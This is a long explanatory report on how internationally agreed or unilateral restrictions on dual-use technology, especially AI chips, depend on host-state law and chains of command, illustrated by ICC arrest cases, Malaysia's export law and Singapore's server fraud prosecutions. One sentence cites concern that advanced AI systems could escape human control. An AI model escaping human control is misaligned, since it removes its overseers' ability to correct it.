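# Enforcing internationally agreed restrictions on dual-use technology through host-state authorities

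## What it means to rely on another state's authorities

International restrictions on people and technology often apply in places where whoever imposed them has no police. A court in The Hague can order an arrest in central Africa, and the US government can forbid the delivery of a computer chip to a warehouse in Southeast Asia. But the officers who could make the arrest or open the warehouse work for the host state, the state where the restricted person, item or data centre is located. The requesting party, which is the court, international body or foreign government that wants the restriction enforced, has to ask the host state to act. Much of the control of dual-use technology (goods, software or knowledge with both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones) depends on how the host state responds.

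A case from outside technology shows how this arrangement can fail. In August 2006 the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court that tries individuals for war crimes and other grave crimes, issued a warrant for Bosco Ntaganda, a militia commander in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Congo had joined the court's treaty and was obliged to cooperate. Ntaganda cannot have been hard to find, since he became a general in the Congolese army in 2009 as part of a peace agreement, according to the Indian news site The Wire. But neither the Congolese authorities nor UN agencies arrested him, and no foreign police force had the right to enter the country and do so. He stayed free until March 2013, when he walked into the US embassy in Rwanda and asked to go to The Hague. By contrast, Belgian authorities arrested another Congolese leader, Jean-Pierre Bemba, one day after the court issued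 its warrant for him in May 2008.

### The rule against enforcement on foreign territory

Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction, its legal power over people and things, into making rules, judging cases, and enforcing rules and judgments. When a state acts beyond its own border, international law restricts enforcement far more than rule-making or judging.

The leading judgment, in the *Lotus* case, dates from 1927. A French and a Turkish ship had collided on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, and France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey. Its judgment, reproduced by WorldCourts, held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or custom permits it. However, the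 court left states wide discretion to apply their own laws and courts to events abroad.

Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, thinks that last part is too generous. He argues that state practice supports a law with foreign reach only where the state has a sufficient connection to the matter, such as the offender's nationality or a substantial effect at home. He sees no controversy about enforcement abroad, which he calls "absolutely unlawful" without the host's consent. So a government may write a rule about a server hall in another country and fine its own companies for breaking it, but it has no right to send officers there without that consent.

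A state may use its police or judicial powers on another state's territory if the host state consents. The host state can give this consent through a standing treaty or a single agreement, as when the Netherlands let a Scottish court sit on Dutch soil to try two Libyans for the Lockerbie bombing. Consent can also be informal, and police forces often investigate in each other's countries on the basis of informal contacts.

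States sometimes break the rule to seize a person. Israeli agents abducted Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, and US agents abducted the doctor Humberto Alvarez-Machain from Mexico in 1990. Courts in Israel and the United States ruled that the abductions did not bar trial. A strong state may accept the resulting dispute to capture one man, but breaking the rule is a poor way to monitor thousands of chips for years, because the state would have to break the law again at every visit.

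International bodies have fewer fallback options than states do. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has no police and relies on countries to arrest and transfer suspects, freeze their assets and enforce sentences, according to *The crimes*, a page on its website. The Coalition for the ICC's *State cooperation* adds that the court needs countries to protect witnesses and give investigators access. Governments designed the court this way to limit the intrusion on their sovereignty. Askarisirchi (2025), in *International Criminal Court (ICC) and the Pursuit of Global Justice*, traces the ICC's weakness to the compromises of the 1998 negotiations and notes that the assembly of member states that oversees the court cannot compel any member to act.

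Inspectors likewise depend on the host to let them into a site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that the other parties could presume a violation if the host refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or could define the refusal itself as a violation. Either would give the other parties grounds to respond, but the inspectors would still be unable to enter.

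### AI chips, data centres and why states restrict them

An advanced AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Training or running an AI system consists mostly of such calculations. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the power, cooling and fast connections that let the chips work together as one machine. Users can be anywhere, because remote access lets them send work to the chips over a network without any chip crossing a border.

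Computing power, or compute, has two measures that are easy to confuse, the total number of operations in a job, counted in FLOP, and speed, in operations per second. US export rules use a speed measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 16,000. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100 or H200 chips. If 750 H100s ran for ninety days at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The difference matters for enforcement because a customs officer can look up a chip's TPP from its model number, but an observer outside the building has little evidence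 of how many operations a training run used.

Governments have both military and broader reasons for wanting to limit these chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, described them as critical for military advantage in a 2024 announcement about its China rules. In a separate 2024 rule on data centres, BIS called AI a "quintessential dual-use technology" and listed health care, education and food among the things it could improve. Baker and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems could make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop or could escape human control, concerns that even rival powers might share. Restricting chips is one way to address these risks because the most advanced models need so many of them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes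 large clusters of advanced chips as necessary for training such models. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to the use of thousands of chips over several months, which would leave smaller users unaffected.

### Five sources of restriction

What the host owes the requesting party depends on where the restriction comes from.

A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. Members of the ICC have a legal duty to cooperate from the first investigation to the prison sentence, but they can leave. Burundi withdrew in 2017 and the Philippines announced its withdrawal in 2018, both because of the court's interest in their governments' conduct, according to The Wire.

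A binding UN Security Council resolution reaches further, since UN members must carry it out whether or not they agreed to it. In 2005, the Council gave the ICC jurisdiction over crimes in Darfur, although Sudan had never joined the court. But any of the five permanent members can veto such a resolution, so one aimed at a permanent member or its close ally has little chance of passing. Even a resolution that passes may produce few arrests. Askarisirchi reports that the Sudanese suspects remain at large, apart from one man who gave himself up.

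An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a licence before sending listed items or technology to certain places, users or uses. Informal export-control groups rest on political promises, so a member that delays acting on them does not breach a treaty. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main such group for dual-use goods, about forty governments agree on common lists, and each then decides what to put into its own law and which licences to grant.

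In a bilateral deal, the host accepts conditions in return for something it wants. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) gives the example of chip authorisations for certain Middle Eastern countries, which the US government made subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The two governments can write such a deal as a treaty, which binds them both, or rely only on licence conditions, which bind the companies concerned and may not require the host's police to do anything.

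A state has the weakest claim on a host's authorities when it relies on a unilateral control, a restriction that it makes by its own law and that other states have not agreed to enforce. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) describes one such control. Exporters need a US licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, even if the company receiving them is somewhere else. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises a November 2026 rule that extends this requirement to data centres abroad that provide such companies with significant compute. The country where the chips arrive has no duty under international law to check any of this. Its own law may even forbid compliance. After disputes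 over the reach of US legislation, Britain in 1980 and the European Union in 1996 adopted what Kamminga calls blocking statutes, which prohibit compliance with certain foreign measures.

Most of the AI chip restrictions now in force are unilateral. Even before the November rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), US law required licences for advanced chips going to about forty countries, and for companies with headquarters in China wherever they operated. No treaty or Security Council resolution backs those requirements, and the US government can change them alone. In January 2026 it replaced its policy of denying certain chip sales to China with case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not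 enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broad licensing scheme published that January, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, so a host government that had trained its customs service on the 2025 text would have wasted the effort.

Whether a chip restriction is "internationally agreed" needs checking case by case. A workable test is whether a customs officer in the host state could show a local judge a document that gives a legal basis for enforcing it. The officer could do this if the host has adopted a matching control of its own, but probably not if the only text is a US regulation.

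Even a firm legal obligation does not reliably predict what a government will do. Congo had a treaty duty to arrest Ntaganda but made him a general. The United States and Rwanda, neither of which was a member of the International Criminal Court, cooperated in sending him to The Hague.

### The steps, and why they fail

Suppose a requesting party tells the host state that a particular warehouse holds smuggled chips. Seven things then have to go right:

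1. The host's own law must give some official the power to act. A foreign statute will not do it, and a treaty may not either until the host has carried it into local law.
2. Someone with authority must order that official to use the power.
3. Officers must detect the goods, which means finding the warehouse and recognising what is in it.
4. They must gather evidence that a local court will accept, for instance on who owns the chips and where they were going.
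5. They must seize the chips or, where the restriction concerns a person, make the arrest.
6. A prosecutor must bring a case and a judge must hear it. For a suspect wanted by a foreign or international court, surrender takes the place of a local trial.
7. Somebody must follow up, by keeping the seized chips off the market, collecting the fine and watching for the same people under a new company name.

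The order of the steps varies. With an arrest warrant, the request comes before the search, while a customs officer may find a suspicious crate before anyone has made a request. But a failure at any step can undo the rest. If the steps were independent, each would have to succeed about 91 times in 100 for the whole chain to succeed even half the time. In practice they are not independent, because a government that badly wants the result will find a way around a missing form or a slow prosecutor, while one that does not can let the case lapse at whichever step is most convenient.

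Host states fail to enforce restrictions for three general reasons. The first is a lack of legal authority, where officials would act but no local law lets them, and the remedy is legislation. The second is a lack of capacity, where the authorities don't have enough staff, skills, money, equipment or information, and outside help can do some good. The third is a lack of political will, where the state's leaders are not ready to accept the consequences of enforcement, such as losing an investor, offending a neighbour or restarting a war. The ICC's founding treaty contains a rough version of this division, since the court may take a case only where national authorities are "unwilling or unable" to prosecute it.

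Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a government is unable to act or unwilling to. A government that does not want to act can claim for years that it lacks the necessary law, even though it is responsible for proposing that law. It can also keep its inspectorate too small to find violations, then blame the lack of staff. The cause is clearer in Ntaganda's case than in most, because he was a general and the army could presumably have found him. The more likely obstacle was that arresting him would have put the peace agreement at risk, a serious concern that a government could reasonably weigh. A requesting party that mistakes the cause will choose the wrong remedy. Training customs officers achieves little if the minister has decided that they should find nothing, and threatening a government that has no one able to recognise a restricted chip is likely to produce promises but no enforcement.

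## Turning the restriction into local law

A missing law is the easiest of these obstacles to check for, because governments publish their statutes. Before signing anything, a requesting party can find out whether an officer who opened the warehouse would have any legal power over the chips inside.

### What an official needs before acting

When a customs officer finds a crate of AI servers that a foreign government wants stopped, the law of her own state has to supply four things. The first is an offence, because courts in most countries can convict people only of what was already a crime when they did it. The second is a control list that describes the restricted goods closely enough for her to tell them from ordinary ones. The third is an office with the power to grant and refuse licences, since otherwise the state can only ban the goods outright or let them all through. The fourth is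 a power to hold the crate while someone checks it, without which the owner can demand the servers back immediately and perhaps sue for the delay.

Many export laws also have a catch-all clause, which requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows they are going to a weapons programme or the government has warned the exporter that they are. A prosecutor who relies on this clause usually has to prove what the exporter knew.

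States differ in whether a treaty can supply any of this by itself. In monist states, such as the Netherlands, a ratified treaty becomes part of domestic law, and courts can apply its provisions directly if they are precise enough. In dualist states, such as Britain, Malaysia and Singapore, a treaty binds the government towards other governments but gives customs officers no new powers until parliament legislates. The United States falls between the two. Its Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that American courts could not enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice as domestic law without an act of Congress, although a treaty obliged the country to comply with it.

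The difference between monist and dualist states matters less for dual-use technology, because arms control treaties seldom set a prison term or name the office that will issue licences. A monist state, where treaties take effect in domestic law without a separate statute, still has to write those parts itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention expressly requires each member to pass criminal legislation.

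Some states save time with an enabling act, a standing law that lets ministers put later international decisions into effect by order. Britain has had one for Security Council sanctions since 1946. A restriction on AI chips would probably need something similar, because the level of performance considered advanced rises every year or two and few parliaments could amend a statute that often.

### The centrifuge factory in Malaysia

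Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, ran a network that supplied Iran and Libya with equipment for enriching uranium, mainly gas centrifuges. These are fast-spinning cylinders that separate out the kind of uranium used in bombs and reactors. In October 2003 authorities in the Italian port of Taranto seized five containers bound for Libya from a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. The containers held centrifuge parts in wooden boxes with the logo of Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a Malaysian machine shop with about thirty permanent staff.

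Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published an account of the investigation that followed. Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman close to Khan, had given SCOPE an order worth about 13 million ringgit for what he presented as oil and gas parts. He also sent the factory a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, who took back each drawing when the staff had finished the component. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, in grades that were not controlled, from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore. It machined fourteen types of part and shipped them to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. The police found no document showing that SCOPE itself had exported anything to Libya and concluded that its managers did not know what they were making.

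The police also cleared Tahir of breaking any Malaysian law. The Taipei Times (2004) reported that the prime minister's son controlled SCOPE's parent company, which gives some reason to doubt these findings. But the law did have a gap. Malaysia acknowledged in a 2004 report to the United Nations that it had no comprehensive export control system for weapons of mass destruction, according to Lieggi, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Its export laws were primarily "based on economic reasons". Malaysia also had few controls on transshipment, the movement of goods through one country on the way to another.

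Three months after clearing Tahir, the police arrested him under the Internal Security Act, which allowed detention without trial for renewable two-year periods. The prime minister, Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, signed the order, though the Taipei Times noted that he had earlier insisted there was no wrongdoing. A deputy minister said Tahir would not go to court because he had committed his offences "at an international level", Dawn reported. Malaysiakini's *Tahir's arrest averted economic sanctions* reported another official justification, that the network could have put Malaysia in breach of its treaty obligations and brought sanctions on it. Malaysia released him in June 2008 and kept him under police watch, according to the Taipei Times (2008).

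Malaysia had no suitable criminal law, but it held the central figure for four years under a power that many states lack and that it has since repealed. The detention did not lead to a trial, so the evidence was not tested in public. It also gave customs officers no new grounds for stopping the next shipment.

That shipment was likely to come. According to Lieggi, traffickers who supplied Iran moved more of their business to Malaysian ports after Dubai tightened its controls under foreign pressure. From August 2008, the United States charged, convicted or sentenced defendants in at least six cases of American military technology passing through Malaysia. In February 2009, the US ambassador publicly told Malaysia that it needed the political will to prioritize export controls.

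Malaysia passed the law on 5 April 2010, almost six and a half years after the seizure at Taranto and a week before its prime minister was due at a nuclear security summit in Washington. *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) suggests that he did not want to arrive empty-handed. Lieggi gives a similar explanation and adds that US experts helped with the drafting. The case is hard to classify as simply inability or unwillingness. Malaysia lacked the law, but it took years to write one and passed it when its leader wanted better relations with Washington.

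The Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) covers the export, transhipment, transit and brokering of strategic items, along with other activities that "will or may facilitate" the making of weapons of mass destruction. Brokering means arranging a deal between other parties, which was much of what Tahir did. The law also provided for a Strategic Trade Controller to run a single licensing system, and set a minimum prison sentence of five years for violators.

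If the law had been in force in 2002, prosecutors would have had a plausible case against Tahir, but it is less clear that anyone would have stopped the crates. The police showed photographs of the seized parts to specialists at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and its nuclear research institute, and even they could not confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge, because similar parts have many industrial uses. A port officer would probably not have done better. Lieggi reports that diplomats in Malaysia also worried that officials would be reluctant to block high-tech exports without clear proof of a weapons purpose. AI chips are easier in this respect because a control list can set a threshold for total processing performance (TPP).

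### How many states have legislated

Malaysia's Act was also a late response to Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in April 2004, after the Khan network was exposed. Albright and colleagues summarize the resolution as requiring all states to refuse support to non-state actors seeking weapons of mass destruction, to pass and enforce laws against proliferation to them, and to control the related materials.

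Formal compliance is widespread but incomplete. By 2022, more than 180 of the 193 UN members had sent at least one report to the committee that monitors the resolution. The Chemical Weapons Convention's own organisation counts how many members have legislated on a basic set of measures, including prohibitions, penalties and controls on transfers of listed chemicals. Around 2020, about 120 of the 193 members had laws covering the whole set, while the others had covered part of it or had yet to legislate. The convention had by then been in force for more than twenty years.

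Malaysia shows that a count of submitted reports can mean little. It filed its first report under Resolution 1540 promptly, in 2004, and so counted as a reporting state throughout the years when it was a favoured route for smugglers. According to Lieggi, Malaysia mentioned no weaknesses in the report and asserted that it did not need assistance. A count of statutes is better evidence, but it does not show whether the licensing office has refused any licences or whether customs officers know that the control list exists. Lieggi attributes the resolution's limited implementation in Southeast Asia and elsewhere to a shortage of money and technical resources, and adds that most governments in the region regarded it as an unfunded mandate. A government in that position can copy a model law in a few months but leave the office that should apply it almost unstaffed.

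Figures on how the law is used, such as licences refused, shipments held and people convicted, would be more informative. A state with no convictions may have no smuggling, so even these figures need to be read alongside data on what passes through its ports.

### Singapore's substitute for an export control

Singapore has had a comprehensive export control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, since 2002. Its list of controlled goods follows those of four multilateral groups, including the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Act makes it an offence to export, tranship or broker listed goods without a permit, or to give false information about them. But in February 2025 a minister said Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce unilateral controls such as the US chip rules (*Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls*, Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry, 2025).

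The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave the reasoning in the same sitting, which the ministry published as *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). He said that any of about 200 countries could issue export rules, and Singapore cannot enforce them all. He wanted to be able to give the same answer in Beijing and in Washington. He also noted that Singapore's trade is three times its GDP.

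This is a respectable position for a small trading state, and it makes clear to a requesting party what would change the answer. If Wassenaar listed AI chips to the same specification as the US rules, Singapore's existing policy of aligning with that list would bring them under its own Act. But Wassenaar works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could block the listing.

Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025), however, told traders to take other countries' controls into account and warned of action against fraudulent or dishonest evasion. Singapore can take that action under section 424B of the Penal Code, which covers fraud by false representation. US rules lead American suppliers to ask who will use a server and where. A buyer who lies in reply may have committed fraud under Singapore law, even though shipping the server would not itself have been an offence there.

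Police and customs officers raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025 and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men the next day. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the home affairs minister said the inquiry had begun with an anonymous tip-off and that no foreign government had asked for it. Prosecutors later told a court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025).

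The list of defendants grew to four individuals and four companies by July 2026. *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (Singapore Police Force, 2026) gives the fullest account of the charges. Three of the accused were key officers of a group of companies called Aperia. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 they falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end-user of the servers. The fourth, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that his company would keep its servers and lease them out. For each fraud charge, an individual faces up to 20 years in prison, a fine, or both, while a company can only be fined. Prosecutors have also brought money-laundering charges, and the police have barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million.

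No verdict had been reported by 13 November 2026, more than twenty months after the first charges, so the fraud theory had yet to be tested at trial. On that day prosecutors charged a fifth person and two more companies, and the cases against the first four people were still pending, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia*.

If the courts accept this theory, Singapore can pursue later buyers who never spoke to the American supplier. The two companies charged in November, for example, allegedly took 917 servers from Aperia while having reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of fraud. Offenders could face long prison terms, and the state can also go after their profits.

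But this method depends on a lie, and some diversions don't need one. Suppose a Singapore trader buys servers from a reseller who asks no questions, declares truthfully to customs that they are going to a firm in a third country, and sends them there. If the servers aren't on Singapore's own control list, the trader has probably broken no Singapore law, whatever the US rules require. The same is true of a company that intended to keep its servers but sold them a year later when business was bad, provided it was truthful about the sale. A data centre operator that lets a restricted customer use its chips over a network commits this kind of fraud only if it told someone it wouldn't.

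Fraud law also works mostly after the event. A licensing system requires exporters to apply first, so an official can refuse before the goods leave. A fraud investigator has to show that a statement was false, and the evidence may be in other countries. In a related inquiry into a company called Megaspeed, the police found too little evidence to charge its former chief executive over the declarations, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

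Shanmugam argued in March 2025 that the problem was enforcement and that Singapore already had adequate laws for its domestic situation. His argument is fair for dishonest buyers, but only a control on the goods themselves would catch honest re-exporters. Malaysia introduced such a control in July 2025 by requiring a permit to export high-performance US-origin AI chips, as Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes.

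### Laws that forbid compliance

A host's law can also work against a restriction. The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids people and companies in the Union to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, unless the European Commission authorises compliance because refusing would cause serious damage. The annex has covered US sanctions on Cuba and Iran from the start, and in 2018 the EU added further Iran sanctions that the United States was reimposing. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a German telephone company that had cut off an Iranian bank. It held that the ban on compliance applies even without an order from a US authority, but that national courts must weigh whether the burden on the company is disproportionate.

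The annex to the EU's blocking statute does not list US chip controls, so the statute does not stop a European data centre from turning away a customer on BIS's list. That would change if a dispute with the US over chips led the EU to add those controls to the annex.

China's rules are broader and bear more directly on AI. Its commerce ministry's 2021 rules allow the government to prohibit compliance with foreign laws whose reach it considers unjustified. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of the same year forbids any organisation or individual to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations, and lets those harmed sue in Chinese courts. Further regulations followed in 2025. That May, after BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the commerce ministry said that anyone who implemented the US measure might be breaking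 the 2021 law.

In a Southeast Asian host state, the pressure falls on companies first. A data centre operator with assets in China may be sued there for refusing a Chinese customer to comply with a US regulation. The operator's position is somewhat better if the host state has written the restriction into its own law, because the operator can then cite a legal duty in the country where it operates. If China had joined the agreement behind the restriction, Beijing could hardly call the measure discriminatory. Blocking laws therefore threaten unilateral controls much more than agreed ones.

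### Questions for each host's statute book

Before relying on a host, a drafter should have a local lawyer answer the following, with the section of the statute beside each answer:

- Does the treaty or resolution take effect without new legislation? If it does, which law sets the penalty?
- Do the restricted chips meet the specifications on the host's control list? Who can change those specifications, and how long does it take?
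- Does the law cover transit, transhipment and brokering as well as export? Does it cover remote access to chips that stay where they are?
- If every statement about a shipment is true, can an official still refuse it?
- What must a prosecutor prove about the exporter's knowledge, and is there a lesser offence for carelessness?
- On what level of suspicion can an officer hold goods, for how long, and who pays the owner if the suspicion was wrong?
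- Does any blocking, secrecy or data protection law forbid companies to comply or to hand over records?
- When did officials last use each of these powers, and what happened in court?

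## The chain of command: who gives the order and who can stop it

Officials in a host state may hold every legal power on that list and still do nothing, because a power to arrest or seize doesn't oblige anyone to use it. An instruction has to pass through a chain of command, the sequence of offices between the foreign request and the officer who makes the arrest or seizure. Each office can delay or stop the instruction, and most can do so without writing anything down.

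### The offices in between

A request from abroad usually arrives at an embassy or the foreign ministry. It then goes to the justice ministry if it concerns a suspect, or often to the trade ministry if it concerns controlled goods. That ministry brings in a prosecutor or a licensing office. A judge may have to approve the request before police or customs officers act. Meanwhile, someone, often in a different office, has to keep the suspect or the goods from leaving the country.

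| Office | Part in an arrest | Part in a chip case | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy or foreign ministry | Receives the request | Receives the foreign tip-off | The request stops, unless the sender has a second channel |
| Justice or trade ministry | Sends the papers to a prosecutor | Decides on permits, alerts customs | The court has no case; an exporter who needs a permit has to wait |
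| Court | Orders custody and surrender | Extends a seizure | The legal time limit runs out and the suspect or owner gets release |
| Police or customs | Make the arrest | Open and hold the crate | The order stays on paper |
| Immigration, port or airfield | Stops the departure | Stops the loading | The person or crate leaves |

An arrest request stalls if any one of these offices fails to act. For goods, the effect of inaction depends on the law. If the exporter needs a permit, the chips stay where they are until an official issues one. But if the chips are unlisted and customs has only a tip-off from a foreign government, they will ship unless an official steps in. A requesting party therefore has good reason to get an item onto the host's control list rather than rely on asking for help with each shipment.

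### Italy and the missing ministerial step

Osama Elmasry Njeem allegedly ran prison facilities in Tripoli. The ICC (2026) suspects him of murder, torture and rape at one of them, Mitiga. The ICC's *Decision on Italy’s non-compliance with a request for cooperation* (2025) describes what happened when he travelled to Europe. The court's judges issued a warrant on Saturday 18 January 2025, a day after prosecutors learned where he was. Its registry sent urgent arrest requests to six European states. It sent Italy's through the Italian embassy in The Hague, the channel Italy had designated. Police arrested Njeem in Turin on Sunday 19 January.

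Under an Italian law of 2012, the justice minister alone receives the ICC's requests and sends them to the prosecutor general at the Rome Court of Appeal, who then asks the judges to order custody. The minister, Carlo Nordio, did not send them. Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 143/2026* (2026), a judgment of Italy's constitutional court, recounts that the appeal court had received the warrant on the Sunday from the police office that serves as Italy's Interpol bureau. The prosecutor general already had it from the Turin police, but the law required a copy from the minister. The ICC also gave the justice ministry a copy with an Italian translation on the Monday.

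On Tuesday 21 January the prosecutor general asked for Njeem's release because the minister had not transmitted the ICC's request. The appeal court agreed, holding that the ordinary rule allowing police to arrest on their own initiative did not apply. According to Masera (2026), it treated the ministry's absence as a defect that could not be fixed. ICC prosecutors later disputed this, arguing that the 2012 law did not address such arrests and that the minister could have fixed any flaw by sending the papers. The appeal court also returned Njeem's belongings, although the ICC had asked Italy to search him and keep any evidence.

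The interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, moved faster. He ordered Njeem's expulsion on grounds of public policy and national security, and a government aircraft flew Njeem to Libya the same day. The ICC's judges said it was unclear why Njeem had to go to Libya if he was a danger to Italy.

Six days later the justice ministry told the ICC that it had no authority over the release or the return. It said that a release order goes to the director of the detention centre and that the return was a matter for the interior minister alone. Il Riformista's *Nordio invia finalmente le carte per l’arresto di Almasri* counts four successive explanations for what happened. Nordio first blamed the appeal court, then errors in the warrant, then a competing extradition request from Libya. Unipd Centro Diritti Umani's *The International Criminal Court confirms that Italy should respond to the Assembly* dates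 that request's arrival at the ministry to 22 January, after the appeal court had freed Almasri. The fourth explanation, national security, emerged from testimony about meetings at the prime minister's office, where officials feared reprisals against Italians in Libya and more migrant boats.

This last explanation is the most believable. However, the ICC registry offered consultations several times between the Sunday and the Tuesday, and Italy did not raise the risk with the court while Njeem was in custody. Because the process required a step by the minister, the government could free him without refusing the court.

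Germany's handling of another Mitiga suspect suggests how much politics mattered. German authorities arrested Khaled El-Hishri in July 2025 and surrendered him that December, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *The ICC, Non-Cooperation and the Cost of Impunity in Libya*. It quotes the head of a Libyan monitoring group, who points out that El-Hishri was less influential than Njeem and that Germany had less at stake in Libya. A minister who wanted Njeem's surrender could presumably have forwarded the papers on Sunday afternoon, but two cases with several differences between them can't show how much the Italian procedure contributed to the outcome.

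### What followed in The Hague and Rome

In October 2025 the ICC's judges found unanimously that Italy had failed in its obligations. The majority did not report Italy to the Assembly of States Parties, the body of the court's member governments. They noted that Njeem had appeared in Italy suddenly, that Italian officials seemed confused, and that Italy had never received an ICC request to arrest and surrender anyone before.

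They changed course three months later. In the ICC's *Decision to refer Italy’s non-compliance with a request for cooperation* (2026), two of the three judges found it was not clear that Italy would be able and willing to surrender a suspect if the same situation arose again. Italy had promised to cooperate only within the limits of its national security interests, "geopolitical position" and domestic law. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Almasri, la Corte penale sul deferimento dell’Italia all’Assemblea degli Stati membri* (2026) reported that the Assembly's executive committee had invited an Italian representative to its meeting of 1 April 2026. The full Assembly is due to meet from 7 to 17 December.

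In Italy, a special tribunal examined possible charges against Nordio, Piantedosi and an undersecretary, including failure to perform official duties. Parliament blocked the prosecution. Prosecutors were investigating Nordio's former chief of staff for allegedly false statements to the tribunal. The constitutional court ruled in November 2026 that they had not needed parliament's permission in her case, according to Libero Quotidiano's *Caso Almasri, la Consulta*. So the politicians who controlled the decision have protection from trial that their staff lack.

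The Rome appeal judges had asked the constitutional court (Corte costituzionale) to review the 2012 law. In July 2026 the court held the law unconstitutional insofar as it let a minister hold a request without forwarding it. A minister must now forward an ICC request immediately or give the appeal court a reasoned declaration that overriding constitutional principles prevent it. Sky TG24's *Caso Almasri, il ministro Nordio invia le carte alla Procura generale* (2026) reported that Nordio sent the Njeem papers within about a week.

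That was eighteen months too late for the arrest. Libya had announced in June that it had convicted Njeem. But *La Corte dell'Aja* (Scavo, 2026) reports that ICC prosecutors told the UN Security Council in November that he was reportedly moving around freely and that Libya had sent them neither the judgment nor proof of detention. His lawyers maintain that he has been in custody since November 2025.

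### South Africa, where the judges did give the order

On 13 June 2015, Omar al-Bashir, the president of Sudan, flew to Johannesburg for an African Union summit. He had been wanted by the International Criminal Court since 2009. South Africa was a member of the court and had a statute for carrying out its warrants. Under that statute, the head of the justice department forwards the request to a magistrate, who endorses the warrant for use anywhere in the country. But the government had published a notice granting immunity to summit delegates instead of preparing an arrest.

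A non-governmental organisation, the Southern Africa Litigation Centre, went to the High Court in Pretoria the next day, a Sunday. The judge ordered the authorities to keep al-Bashir in the country until the court had ruled, and told the home affairs department to make sure the officials in charge of every exit point received the order. Three judges heard the case on the Monday, and the government's lawyer assured them that al-Bashir was still in South Africa. They ordered his arrest, and the lawyer then told them that al-Bashir had left.

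He had flown out earlier that day from Waterkloof, an air force base near Pretoria. The home affairs department later said in an affidavit that his passport was not among those the Sudanese delegation showed to its officers.

The litigation had bypassed any inactive ministry, because the judges addressed the responsible officials directly. But a court has no aircraft, border guards or soldiers, and at Waterkloof the executive controlled all three. An immigration officer there who asked for the missing passport would have been stopping a head of state whom her own ministers had invited. Officers in that position tend to wait for an instruction from someone senior enough to take responsibility for the consequences. A court order should give them the same protection, though an officer may reasonably wonder whether the judges will still be able to protect her when her superiors review her career.

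The courts did have some effect afterwards. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal ruled in 2016 that the government had acted unlawfully, and the government withdrew a further appeal. The ICC took this into account in 2017 when it decided not to refer South Africa to the Assembly or the Security Council. In 2023, Vladimir Putin, also under an ICC warrant, was due at a summit in Johannesburg. An opposition party went to court to secure his arrest, and he took part by video. The earlier judgments had made it harder to arrange a repeat of Waterkloof, although Putin may have had other reasons to stay at home.

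### The Philippines, where the president's office wanted the arrest

Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, landed in Manila from Hong Kong on 11 March 2025. Police arrested him at the airport under an ICC warrant for killings in his campaign against drugs, and he was on a chartered jet to the Netherlands that night. The Philippines had left the court six years earlier. The ICC claimed jurisdiction over killings from before the withdrawal, but it was debatable whether Manila still had a duty to cooperate.

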